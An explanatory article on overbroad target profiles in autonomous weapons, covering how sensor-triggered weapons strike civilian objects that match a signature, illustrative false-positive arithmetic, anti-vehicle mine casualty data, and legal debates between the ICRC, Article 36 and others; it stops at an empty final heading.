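# Overbroad Target Profiles in Autonomous Weapons: Strikes on Objects That Only Match a Signature

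## How a weapon fires on a target profile

Some weapons fire when their sensors detect a preset pattern, called a target profile, without a person checking what produced it. A civilian truck can give off much the same heat as a military one, so the campaign group Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warn that such weapons will also strike things their users never meant to hit or have no right to attack. A profile that matches too much in this way is overbroad.

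Autonomous weapon systems are weapons that, once someone has activated them, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. There is no universally agreed definition. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) identifies the most cited definition as that of a 2023 US defence directive, which classes a weapon system as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further input from its operator. The ICRC's reading of the term includes landmines and the systems that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles.

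### Where the term comes from

Article 36 is a UK non-profit organisation of policy and advocacy specialists that works to reduce harm from weapons. Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash founded it in Oslo in January 2011. According to its founding notice, it is named after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. That article requires states to check whether international law forbids the weapons they develop or acquire. Governments carry out these reviews themselves, and the organisation has no official role in them.

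The ICRC was founded in 1863 and says in its mission statement that it originated the Geneva Conventions. It is neutral in conflicts, and governments take its interpretations of the law seriously, though they are not bound by them.

Moyes made the target profile a subject in its own right in Article 36's discussion paper *Target profiles* (August 2019). Governments had by then spent five years discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose parties meet in Geneva, but they still disagreed about what they were discussing. Some delegations had complex future machines in mind, and others had weapons already in service. Moyes proposed starting from the technical process that all these weapons share. The defence industry already used the term "target profile". At the Geneva talks in March 2019, Britain had spoken of limiting a machine's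 "target sets or profiles". Article 36's earlier papers had called the same thing "proxy data".

By May 2021 the term "target profile" was part of the ICRC (2021) definition of an autonomous weapon. After a person activates or launches it, such a weapon triggers a strike in response to information from its surroundings and "on the basis of a generalized 'target profile'". The ICRC explained the term as technical indicators that stand in for a target. For lay readers, it described autonomous weapons as "weapons that fire themselves when triggered by an object or person". ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from October 2025 reissued with updates in March 2026, keeps the definition and gives examples of what a profile might contain. For a type of military vehicle, these are its shape, its heat or radar signature, and its speed and direction.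 A generalized profile therefore describes a kind of tank rather than a particular tank. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) now uses the term in the wording of a proposed ban on weapons that target people.

### Sensor, analysis, force

Article 36 divides the working of these weapons into three steps and names the whole the "sensor-analysis-force process".

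1. A sensor produces data about the surroundings. It may measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. The trace that an object gives the sensor is the object's signature.
2. A mechanism or a computer compares the reading with the target profile.
3. If the reading falls within the profile, and the system's other conditions allow it, the weapon applies force at that place and moment. Otherwise it does not fire.

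A target profile, then, is the set of sensor conditions under which a weapon applies force without a person assessing the sensor data.

A pressure-activated anti-personnel mine carries out all three steps with hardly any machinery. The pressure plate is the sensor, a spring that compresses under enough weight does the analysis, and the explosion is the force. In Moyes's example, the entire profile is "weight greater than 10kg", which contains very little that is specific to soldiers. An anti-vehicle mine works the same way, with a higher threshold and more explosive. The thresholds vary between models. Moyes's paper uses 150 kg as its example for vehicles, while in a later conversation he mentioned 30 or 50 kg and upwards (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi 2021, *Article 36 Podcast episode 2*, transcript).

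More elaborate weapons may process the raw signal in several layers before the comparison. The three steps also do not need to happen inside one object. A sensor on one platform can feed software that sets off a munition on another, so Article 36 prefers to define these weapons by the process rather than by physical form.

Designers normally fix the profile long before anyone uses the weapon. Minor and colleagues describe how this might work for an anti-tank weapon. The designers consider the available sensors, reason that an infrared sensor could detect the heat of the engine, and base the profile on that heat. This first translation turns a human idea ("tank") into a pattern of data. A second translation happens in the field, when the machine compares its sensor readings with the stored pattern. This comparison doesn't involve the original idea, so an object that nobody had in mind can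 set off the weapon if its signature is close enough. Software could in principle also build or alter a profile after activation, a capability that Article 36 wants states to prohibit.

Before activation, people settle the target profile, choose the weapon, and decide where and for how long to switch it on. After activation, the ICRC stresses, the user does not choose which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where, and probably will not know. The user does set the area and period in which the sensors can trigger force, which Article 36 describes as an envelope of time and space. This envelope may be much smaller than the range and endurance of the machine that carries the weapon. For example, a drone might fly for two hours but search for targets during only ten minutes of the flight.

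Some proponents of these weapons describe the machine as making a "decision". The ICRC objects that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. It also holds that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last moment a person can assess the attack without having to intervene. Others say it begins when an object triggers the strike, and the law does not explicitly settle the question.

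A weapon can be autonomous even if a human supervises it. Operators watch almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time, with mines an obvious exception, and can call off a strike, but the weapon will fire if they do nothing. The remote-controlled "sentry guns" that guard certain borders and military bases fall outside the definition because, as far as the ICRC knew in 2021, a user still had to authorise each use of force, although the software picks out human targets by itself. Commercial developers had already offered versions that would meet the definition, and many remote-controlled weapons could become autonomous with only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine.

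### A "what" and a "where and when"

Ordinary guns, artillery shells and aircraft bombs need no target profile. A commander judges that the target is at a certain place at a certain time and directs force there, though a computer may do the aiming. Article 36 describes this as applying force to a "where and when". The target can be anything with a location, because the weapon needs no model of it.

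The user of a weapon with a target profile specifies a "what", meaning a kind of thing to strike. The place and time of the strike depend on where and when something matching that description comes within sensor range. Moyes took this contrast from Heather Roff, who drew it at a CCW meeting of experts in April 2016.

Shells and mines can both hit the wrong thing. Faulty intelligence or a mechanical failure can send a shell into the wrong building, but a person still decided what it should hit and when. Nobody made that decision about the particular vehicle that set off a mine.

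Certain shells and bombs carry a sensor that works only at the point of detonation, and Moyes leaves them in the "where and when" group because their trajectory makes the sensor's reading inevitable. Guided missiles are harder to classify. With some of them, an operator selects one specific object, or the radar signal that represents it, and the missile then uses its sensors to home in. These missiles resemble "what" weapons because no person sets the exact time and place of impact, but a person has chosen the object to hit, so Article 36 puts them in a separate, middle category. The ICRC similarly holds that "locking on" to a target that someone has already defined does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. The practical test in its 2021 background paper is whether a person chooses the specific target. Other missiles fail that test because they find their own targets by profile.

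Armed forces want "what" weapons mainly because the user does not need to know where the target is, or even whether there is one. Proponents also cite speed, the ability to close off an area without posting soldiers there, and the ability to keep attacking when the enemy jams the radio link to an operator. A force can also field more unmanned weapons when it does not need an operator for each strike.

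### Signatures in use today

Weapons already in service rely on several kinds of signature. Many landmines respond to weight, the crudest of these. Some "sensor-fuzed" anti-armour munitions respond to heat and shape together. Article 36 cites a legal commentary that names the SMArt 155, the BONUS and the submunitions of the BLU-108, all programmed with profiles typical of armoured fighting vehicles. Some torpedoes respond to sound. Missile-defence systems use radar, and their profiles may combine an incoming object's radar signature with its speed and direction.

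Radar can also be the signature in an attack on a ground target. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area and dive when they detect a match, have autonomous modes for attacking enemy radars.

A weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence to fire on a target profile. The ICRC says that such weapons "can be technically rudimentary or complex", and counts mines among the rudimentary ones. States agreed on rules for one kind, automatic contact mines at sea, in 1907. A weapon of this type has a target profile whether or not it uses machine learning, but machine learning can make the profile harder to understand, because a system that has learned its pattern from examples may give its user no way to see which features count.

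So far, most of these weapons have been used under tight limits. Armed forces generally use them against missiles, military radars, warships and similar targets, in places where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. Many are fixed in position. Landmines are the major exception, and their record is the main reason a simple target profile can worry people as much as a sophisticated one. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) finds the need for regulation "less acute" for weapons that attack only objects, since their designers can often rely on very distinct markers of a type of platform. That is a fair description of a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, but the ICRC is looking at the trend towards mobile, offensive weapons used against more types of target and in more situations. Neither organisation wants to ban everything that has a target profile. Moyes told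 the podcast that many such systems are in use without distinct humanitarian problems.

### The legal terms

The warnings rest largely on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL binds the people who use a weapon, not the weapon itself. Five of its terms, all set out by the ICRC, come up constantly in the debate.

The rule of distinction requires parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. They may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks and warships are military objectives by nature, while a hotel becomes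 one by use when troops are staying in it and can lose that status when they leave.

An indiscriminate attack strikes military objectives and civilians or civilian objects without distinction, because the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker should expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions are the steps attackers must take, so far as feasible, to spare civilians, such as verifying that the target is a military objective and calling off the attack if it turns out not to be.

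## Why a profile also matches civilian objects

Whether an object is a military objective depends on its part in the fighting, which no sensor measures directly. Designers therefore have to pick a measurable trait that their intended targets usually have, but other objects tend to have it too.

### Two overlapping sets

Article 36 illustrates the problem with two overlapping circles. One contains the things the user intends to attack, and the other contains everything that matches the target profile. Where they overlap, the weapon strikes what the user intended. Objects that match the profile but aren't intended targets are false positives, and intended targets that don't match are false negatives. A false positive is often a civilian vehicle, but it may also be a vehicle from the user's own side.

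The size of the overlap varies greatly between weapons. A profile built on the sounds of individual enemy ships would match few things other than the intended targets. A pressure-activated anti-personnel mine is close to the opposite extreme, because its profile matches anyone who steps on it, soldier or civilian, as well as many animals and all vehicles. An anti-vehicle mine has a narrower profile, but it still matches every bus.

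More detailed signatures narrow the profile further, but only where the intended targets differ from everything else. In one ICRC example, a weapon triggered by the signature of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, which has a different shape and sound. In another, a weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over carries a high risk of striking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A sharper sensor would do little to protect those civilians, since the trucks may be the same model and differ only in who is inside and why.

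An overbroad profile can lead an autonomous weapon to strike a civilian object even when nothing malfunctions. According to the ICRC, whether the weapon hits what it should depends on several things, including the accuracy of the sensor, the reliability of the software and fuze, and the accuracy of the strike. Hacking and enemy deception can cause further errors. Overbreadth is a separate fault that lies in the profile. For example, the sensor may correctly read the heat of a bus engine, the software may correctly find that the reading falls within the profile, and the munition may then hit the bus where it was aimed.

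This affects how engineers should test such weapons. If they test a heat-seeking weapon only on armoured vehicles, they will learn that it hits armoured vehicles, but not whether it also hits buses. Article 36 objects to telling a commander, based on such a test, that the weapon targets only armoured vehicles. Someone first has to examine what else matches the target profile.

### Engine heat: an example with numbers

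The main example in Article 36's paper is a weapon that responds to the heat of any vehicle engine. A commander wants to use it to destroy enemy armoured vehicles in an area where civilians are also driving. If the weapon strikes only once, its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. The paper does not quantify this.

Suppose the area contains M military vehicles and C civilian ones. A military vehicle matches the profile with probability t, and a civilian vehicle matches with probability f. Vehicles come within range at random, one after another, and the weapon strikes the first that matches. The chance that it hits a civilian vehicle is then

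fC / (tM + fC)

The numerator is the expected number of civilian matches, and the denominator is the total number of matches. The values below are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

| Case | M | C | t | f | Chance of hitting a civilian vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly any warm engine matches | 10 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Profile excludes most civilian vehicles | 10 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 33% |
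| Very narrow profile | 10 | 90 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 13% |
| Nearly any warm engine matches, but few civilians | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9% |

In the first case, the profile does nothing to separate the two kinds of vehicle, so the risk depends only on the mix of traffic. In the second, a third of strikes still hit civilian vehicles even though the profile wrongly accepts only one in twenty of them, because there are nine civilian vehicles for every military one. The very narrow profile lowers this share to 13% but misses four in ten military vehicles. The crude profile's share is lower than 13% when there is only one civilian vehicle in the area.

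Written as odds, the formula gives the odds of a civilian hit against a military one as f/t multiplied by C/M, where f/t depends on the profile and C/M on the surroundings. With nine civilian vehicles for every military one, a military vehicle would have to be almost 900 times as likely to match the profile as a civilian one to bring the risk of a civilian hit down to 1%. If the area contains no military vehicles, any vehicle the weapon strikes is civilian, however small f is. This can easily happen, because part of the appeal of these weapons is that the user does not need to know whether a target is there.

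Designers can usually lower f by making the profile stricter, but this tends to lower t as well. Article 36 observes that a very narrow profile may have few uses and may miss real targets whose readings don't fit it closely enough. A cruder profile matches more of the intended targets but also more of everything else, so it may need tighter controls on where people use it. A sensor that detects a trait in which tanks and lorries differ can reduce both false matches and missed targets, so the trade-off depends on the technology.

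The two errors also harm different people. With a false negative the attacker misses a target, while a false positive may kill a family in a car. An army that judges a weapon by the number of tanks it destroys has a reason to prefer the wider profile, unless it also counts false positives.

The usual practice of keeping these weapons away from civilians amounts to holding C close to zero. The ICRC thinks this limits the danger but does not remove it. In its view, the risk that something unintended will trigger a strike depends on how reliable the weapon is in the particular circumstances, and may grow as the surroundings become more complex.

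### More strikes, more time, more ground

The more times a weapon can strike, the more likely it is to hit at least one civilian vehicle. The very narrow profile in the table has a 13% risk per strike. If each strike carries that risk independently, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle is about 50% after five strikes and 75% after ten.

False positives are unlikely to be independent. A profile that matches one delivery van will probably match every van of that model, so they may come in clusters. The weapon might make no mistakes in one district and then hit van after van in the next. A good record in one place is therefore weak evidence of how the weapon will perform in another.

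The risk of a false match also grows with time. If ten civilian vehicles an hour pass a weapon waiting beside a road, and each has a 1% chance of matching its profile, the chance of at least one false match is about 10% in the first hour and 91% over a whole day. The traffic and match rates are again illustrative. Article 36 similarly argues that as a weapon encounters more objects, and more varied ones, the difference between what its user intended and what it responds to becomes more likely to matter.

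The user's knowledge also becomes less reliable after the weapon is activated. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, notes that anything from hours to months may pass between activation and the use of force. It finds that longer periods and larger areas generally make the consequences less predictable, though this depends on the weapon and the surroundings. A commander may have good grounds for thinking that a road carries only military traffic at midnight. By eight in the morning, M and C may be quite different, but the weapon is still using the same profile.

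A large warhead that strikes a false positive will also harm people nearby, and a commander who doesn't know where the strike will happen cannot check the surroundings first. Article 36 therefore wants commanders to understand and control both the number of strikes and the force of each.

### Profiles learned from examples

The user of a weapon triggered by engine heat can predict most of its false positives by common sense, because they are other things with warm engines. Machine learning can remove this ability, because the user may not know which features produce a match. Article 36 adds that the false positives might bear no similarity to the target that a human could perceive. A commander who sees nothing resembling a tank in an area could therefore still be wrong about what the weapon will hit.

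Article 36 wrote in a November 2019 policy note that commanders who don't know which characteristics trigger the weapon cannot assess whether the conditions for false positives are present. The profile may also reflect a bias in the training data. Users can no longer estimate f in the formula by thinking about what the sensor measures, so they have to rely on tests. Tests provide the most information about vehicles like those tested, and rather little about a local make of minibus that nobody included.

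Boulanin and colleagues call this "unpredictability by design", and it adds to the uncertainty about when and where the weapon will strike. The ICRC is even more concerned about systems whose functioning can change after an attack has begun. If a weapon keeps learning once it is active, values of t and f measured beforehand may no longer describe its profile. Complex swarms raise a related problem because their behaviour may emerge from interactions among many machines. The ICRC thinks users could then predict performance only as a range of probabilities that depends on the conditions they expect the swarm to meet.

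A learned profile may still be better than a simple one, perhaps much better, at telling a tank from a lorry. Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that machines could outperform people at recognising objects only in narrow circumstances, and that they struggled to recognise intent or context. Machine vision has advanced a lot since then, so those limits are a poor guide to what such systems can do now.

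A civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed remains hard to classify because its shape and heat are those of any other truck. Software would have to infer from context what the truck is being used for. Article 36 acknowledges that future profiles might do something like this by taking account of earlier sensor data or modelling parts of the context. Such a profile might make fewer mistakes overall, but its user might find it harder to predict which mistakes it will make.

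### Evidence from mines and sensor-fuzed munitions

Anti-vehicle mines show how civilians can match a simple target profile. In 2001 the British organisation Landmine Action investigated whether ordinary human actions could set off these mines, in a study called *Civilian Footsteps*. Sports scientists at Loughborough University found that a person jumping down from the back of a light goods vehicle can press hard enough to detonate one, and that a skipping child can easily exceed 150 kg, a common threshold for these mines. Article 36 cites a January 2002 *New Statesman* article for these results.

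A moving body presses on the ground with more than its own weight, so a pressure threshold that seems to rule out people on foot may not do so. The finding about the force a child can produce doesn't show how often children have set off such mines. The risk also depends on the mine. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices*, a list compiled from material dating up to 2001, gives a firing pressure of 150 to 250 kg for one mine in Argentina's stockpile and 300 kg for another, which leaves a good deal more room for error.

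In a working paper of November 2003, when governments were discussing sensitive fuzes at the CCW, Russia maintained that the fuzes of modern anti-vehicle mines could classify their target "with a probability exceeding 0.95". It is unclear from this passage, which Article 36 quotes, whether the fuzes can tell tanks from lorries or only vehicles from people. Even if a fuze classified both military and civilian vehicles correctly 95% of the time, on a road with nine civilian vehicles for every military one, nearly a third of the vehicles it struck would be civilian.

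Casualty figures show what happens in practice. SIPRI and the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) recorded incidents that involved, or probably involved, anti-vehicle mines. Hofmann, Hwang and colleagues (2019), in *Global mapping and analysis of anti-vehicle mine incidents in 2018*, count 727 incidents and 2,077 people killed or injured from 2015 to 2018. Civilians made up 55% of the casualties whose status was known. The share moved around from year to year:

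- In 2015 civilians were 60% of 598 casualties, as GICHD (2016) reported.
- The figure for 2016 was 46% of 423, according to Bjertén-Günther, Hofmann and colleagues (2017), in *Global mapping and analysis of anti-vehicle mine incidents in 2016*.
- For 2017, Asylbek Kyzy, Hofmann and colleagues (2018), in *Global mapping and analysis of anti-vehicle mine incidents in 2017*, give 51% of 487.
- In 2018 it was 53%, or 229 of the 429 casualties of known status. Another 140 were of unknown status.

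Of the 118 vehicles whose type was known in the 2018 data, 55 were civilian, another five belonged to humanitarian organisations, and 34 belonged to national security forces. Almost half of the casualties in incidents with civilian vehicles died, compared with 32% in incidents with other vehicles. Armour may explain part of the difference.

Some of these civilians may have been intended targets rather than false positives, and Hofmann and colleagues draw no conclusion about anyone's intentions. Their count also includes some improvised devices. The figures cannot supply values for t and f, because nobody knows how many vehicles of each kind drove along the mined roads. But they do show that a weight threshold gives civilian vehicles no protection on those roads.

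Mali provides a rough check on how much the surroundings matter. In 2018, 23 of the country's 52 incidents took place in two central regions, which are more densely populated than the north. These regions had 85% of the civilian casualties, while all 47 peacekeeper casualties occurred in the north. This pattern fits the formula, though the mine-layers in the centre may also have had different aims.

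Duration is also a problem with mines. Hofmann and colleagues found that they were still causing casualties in several countries whose wars had ended years or decades earlier. In Yemen, where the war was still going on, a vehicle carrying high-energy biscuits for schoolchildren left a narrow cleared path in February 2019 and hit an anti-vehicle mine. The explosion injured two people working for a contractor of the Norwegian Refugee Council, which temporarily suspended its activities.

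Anti-personnel mines, which are even less selective, remain in use. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020, and attributes this partly to new use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines. That total is not comparable with the anti-vehicle figures.

Much less is known about sensor-fuzed munitions. Their profiles of heat and shape should exclude far more civilian vehicles than a weight threshold does. However, a 2010 commentary on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, edited by Gro Nystuen and Stuart Casey-Maslen, stated that these munitions distinguish only between objects that fit the profile and objects that do not, rather than between military objectives and civilian objects. In a passage that Article 36 quotes, it added that "it is not known what analysis has been done" to compare the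 profiles with those of common civilian objects. Manufacturers or armed forces may have made such comparisons without publishing them. The commentary does not show that a lorry or a tractor would set off one of these munitions, but it found no public evidence that would let a commander rule this out. It considered their use more likely to be lawful against an area of desert full of military vehicles than in a populated area where civilian vehicles are mixed in.

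## What the law requires and which limits have been proposed

IHL does not mention autonomous weapons, apart from treaties on particular kinds such as landmines. Commanders who use these weapons must apply the general rules on attacks before they know what the weapons will hit.

### Judging every strike in advance

The ICRC argues that each strike by an autonomous weapon is an act of violence against the adversary and must therefore comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Only people can apply those rules, and nobody chooses the target after activation, so people have to make the legal assessment before they activate the weapon. The ICRC concludes that users must make sure that every possible strike will be lawful, "whoever or whatever may trigger such strikes", over the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. They must also allow for reasonably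 foreseeable changes before the strike.

Before using a target profile, a commander has to assess whether each object that might match it is a military objective, as they would for a single building they planned to shell. Nobody could do this for a large area over a long period, so the ICRC regards strict limits on area, duration and type of target as necessary for making the assessment at all.

In an ICRC example, a commander activates a weapon against a type of enemy troop carrier in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The ICRC calls this an indiscriminate attack, even though the commander wants to hit only troop carriers and could lawfully use the same weapon elsewhere. It takes the same view of a commander who activates the weapon without knowing whether anything else could trigger it, and likens using a weapon with unpredictable effects to firing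 blind. Article 36 agrees that commanders cannot excuse destroying civilian vehicles by saying they didn't know the vehicles matched the profile.

"Every possible strike" can hardly mean every conceivable strike, since any sensor can fail. The ICRC elsewhere asks that users be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". It gives no figure, and much of the legal dispute is about how much certainty is enough.

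### Military by nature, or only by use

The object that triggers a strike must be a military objective when the strike happens, not only when the user activates the weapon. Tanks and warships contribute to military action in much the same way from day to day, but a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it is carrying them.

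Objects can also become military objectives by purpose, meaning the enemy intends to use them militarily. An attacker has to infer that intention from signs that the ICRC considers too varied and context-dependent to standardise in a profile. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers, in case of doubt, to presume that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes are civilian.

The submarine discussed earlier has both a stable status and a distinctive signature, whereas the utility trucks have neither. The two usually occur together, but an object can have a stable status without a distinctive signature. The troop carrier, for example, is a military vehicle by nature, yet civilian vehicles may match its profile. A rule about what users may aim at therefore doesn't determine what the weapon will hit, so the ICRC needs further restrictions to address the difference.

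At a SIPRI workshop of 27 legal experts in Stockholm in November 2022, the majority view was that military objectives by nature are the easier case (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023, *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*). The experts did not reach agreement on banning attacks on other objects. One participant argued that the important question was which targets can be translated into technical indicators.

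People are even harder to describe in a profile. A soldier who lays down a weapon to surrender may produce much the same sensor readings as one preparing to shoulder it. Wounded soldiers can become protected within seconds, and they might move or gesture in countless ways. A civilian who steals weapons from a base remains protected if the motive is personal gain, but not while stealing them to help the enemy. For these reasons the ICRC doubts that a profile could account for all the signs that a person is protected. Article 36 also objects on moral grounds to reducing people to data points in order to kill them, even when they are all soldiers and no civilian is nearby.

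### Can a "specific military objective" be a class?

An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective. Lawyers have traditionally taken "specific" to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified, but the user of a weapon with a target profile has identified only a type of target.

Bruun and colleagues found workshop participants divided over whether a user may lawfully direct a weapon at a class of targets. Some thought a specific military objective could be a class of objectives or a "specific target group", so a user could lawfully send a weapon to attack any tank within a class. The United States has similarly argued that a commander may use an autonomous function to engage specific targets that the commander did not know of at activation. Other participants thought the rule in Additional Protocol I against treating several separate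 military objectives as a single one might prohibit a weapon programmed to attack several distinct targets in one mission.

That rule only partly supports the critics. It covers bombardment of clearly separated objectives in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians, so it has little bearing on tanks scattered across a desert.

The broader reading does not make an overbroad profile lawful either. Even if "enemy tanks" can be a specific military objective, a weapon that responds to engine heat attacks a different class of objects, those with warm engines. Unless almost nothing else in the area will match the profile, the user cannot claim to have directed the weapon at tanks.

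### What attackers have to verify

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to check, so far as feasible, that a target is a military objective. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this duty applies to the particular object under attack. On this reading, the duty includes checking whether a detected object is a mobile rocket launcher or a lorry, even if all mobile rocket launchers count as military objectives by nature.

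Sari divides verification into four tasks:

- gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings
- assessing how reliable that information is
- deciding whether the target is legally a military objective
- confirming that the object about to be struck is the one to which all this applies.

The last of these cannot happen until an object has been selected. Sari therefore argues that nobody can complete the verification when the weapon is activated, and that the ICRC is wrong to place the whole assessment at that point.

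The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, illustrates how people and machines might share the work of identifying targets. It compares the radar emissions it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. Before launch, people legally classify such radars as military objectives and compile the library. The munition then confirms each target by its hostile emission, the same feature that defines the category.

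The other case is modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that can recognise targets by their appearance. Sari imagines such a weapon searching for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown at launch. It would classify vehicles by learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, so how well it verified targets would depend on how closely those features correspond to military status. An overbroad profile would therefore make the verification defective.

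The governments that negotiated Additional Protocol I rejected an absolute duty to verify targets as unrealistic and settled on what is "feasible". They did not specify how certain an attacker must be, and national manuals differ. Norway's allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France's calls for reasonable certainty. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the danger of misidentification.

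These differences could greatly affect which profiles are allowed. If a third of the strikes under a profile were on civilian vehicles, as in one of the illustrative cases above, the profile would pass Norway's test read literally, but it would be hard to say that it gave reasonable certainty.

The ICRC and Sari both hold people responsible for the attack, but their disagreement affects what a user can do on a road with mixed traffic. For the ICRC, a user must not activate the weapon if civilian vehicles would foreseeably match its target profile. On Sari's account, some of the checking properly happens after activation, so the weapon must be able to do it or send its sensor data to someone who can. Sending the data would slow the attack and remove some of the reason for using the weapon.

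### Incidental harm or a failure of distinction

Suppose the weapon destroys a bus that matched its profile. If the bus counts as incidental harm, the proportionality rule applies, and a commander could weigh a certain number of buses against the tanks the weapon is likely to destroy. That weighing does not apply if hitting the bus is a failure of distinction.

Article 36 says that commanders need to know about objects that only match the target profile, both to judge proportionality and whether the weapon would strike without distinction. It does not settle the legal question and suggests further analysis.

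The rule of distinction seems to fit this case better than the proportionality rule. Proportionality concerns incidental harm to people and things in or around a target, but here the weapon selected the bus itself. The ICRC discusses its troop-carrier example under indiscriminate attacks. Sari argues that the proportionality rule applies only once an attack is directed against a specific military objective, and a bus full of civilians is not a military objective.

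States that define an attack broadly might resist this conclusion. The United States considers that a single firing may be only part of an attack, and several other states assess military advantage over an attack as a whole. These states might then present the bus as a side effect of a larger attack on an armoured column. The ICRC accepts that users may sometimes consider strikes together, for example when loitering munitions attack several radars in an assault on one air-defence system. Without such a link, each strike needs its own justification. In any case, considering the strikes together would only increase the military advantage weighed against civilian harm, and the bus would still not be a military objective.

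Bruun and colleagues found broad agreement that a strike on a civilian object does not violate IHL if nobody intended or foresaw the error and the attacker took due care, though the exact standard of care is unclear. A commander could hardly rely on this if common sense or an ordinary test would have shown that buses match the profile. Learned profiles are harder to judge because their users may truthfully say that they did not foresee the error. The question is then whether they took due care in using a weapon whose matches they couldn't predict, and the ICRC would say they did not.

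### The proposed limits compared

Article 36 drafted its rules in 2019 as options for discussion, typically writing that something "could be prohibited". The ICRC says a new treaty must contain the rules it proposes.

| Issue | Article 36 | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles that match civilian and military objects | Ban use where the two are intermingled, or require measures that effectively exclude civilians | Allow only military objectives by nature as targets, and only where civilians and civilian objects are absent |
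| What users must know | What the profile matches, including objects that are not military objectives | Enough to understand, predict and explain how the weapon works and what it will do |
| Profiles that change during use | Ban | Ban if the effects become unpredictable |
| Area, duration and number of strikes | Control them so that commanders can meet their legal obligations | Limit all three |
| Supervision | No separate rule, though an operator's power to intervene can limit duration | Require supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate where feasible, otherwise self-destruction or self-neutralisation |
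| Profiles of people | Ban, with a weaker alternative that requires the exclusion of civilians | Ban |

The two sets of rules would often lead to the same result, but Article 36's rule on mixed matches depends on which objects in the surroundings match the profile. It could allow a torpedo tuned to the sounds of individual enemy warships in a busy shipping lane, because merchant ships would not match. The ICRC's rules would forbid this because civilian ships are present. They would also forbid a profile for requisitioned trucks in an empty desert, which the rule on mixed matches could allow if the enemy's trucks were the only ones there.

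Article 36's rule addresses overbreadth more precisely than the ICRC's restrictions do, but it requires users to know which objects will match a target profile. The ICRC's restrictions offer some protection when users are wrong about this.

The option of excluding civilians has a precedent in the CCW's rules on certain landmines, which require a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor. Article 36 acknowledges that fences deteriorate and that guards may have to flee while the mines still work. It also worries that such rules shift the burden onto civilians to stay away. Article 36's wording mentions excluding civilians but not civilian objects, while the ICRC covers both. An empty lorry that its owner left behind could still match a profile based on shape.

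Autonomous weapons are now used mostly against military hardware away from civilians, so most current use already meets the main conditions that the ICRC proposes. The ICRC takes this as evidence that the limits are workable, and argues that they would be most effective if states agreed on them before developing weapons for other targets. The limits would have little effect on a ship's missile defences and a much larger effect on armies that want mobile weapons to search for vehicles in towns, where an overbroad profile would be most dangerous.

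### Whether existing law is enough

The United States and Britain hold that the existing rules allow heavy reliance on autonomous functions, as long as decisions reflect human agency and people remain accountable. There are good arguments that new rules are unnecessary. If the ICRC is right, existing law already forbids the troop-carrier attack. It may even require an attacker to choose another weapon, where feasible, if that would let someone intervene before a strike and spare civilians. The ICRC itself says that rigorous weapon reviews should already lead to many of the limits it proposes.

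Bruun and colleagues also report the argument that general rules leave commanders more flexibility than a detailed list would. The right precautions against false positives do differ between a shipping lane and a market town.

The argument that existing law is sufficient would be stronger if its supporters agreed on what that law requires. They have not agreed on whether a class of objects can be a specific military objective, how certain a user must be, or how long before a strike someone may make the assessment. The advocacy group Article 36 therefore asks these governments concrete questions, such as whether it is reasonable to say that a weapon that will target certain civilian and military objects should not be used where the two are intermingled. Bruun and colleagues similarly recommend that states compare their readings of the law by working through specific scenarios.

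Each government conducts its own weapon reviews. Reviewers measure a weapon against existing obligations, so they have no explicit rule to apply to something like a profile that changes during use. They also consider only the normal or expected circumstances of use. They can establish that a profile matches buses, but they can't predict how many buses will be on a certain road on a certain day. The ICRC and Article 36 both want reviews, but neither considers them sufficient.

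Another reply is that better technology will reduce the harm. Britain argued in 2019 that emerging technology could improve military decision-making and offer more precise weapons with smaller warheads. Some states and experts told Bruun and colleagues that machine recognition might eventually match or surpass human recognition, and some saw the present limits on relying on machines as technical rather than legal.

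This is a serious argument against basing rules on the faults of today's sensors. A weapon that reliably told tanks from buses would remove many false positives, and a ban that forced an army to return to cruder weapons could kill more civilians. The argument is much less persuasive for objects that are military only because of how they are used, such as borrowed trucks.

### Weapons that hold fire near protected objects

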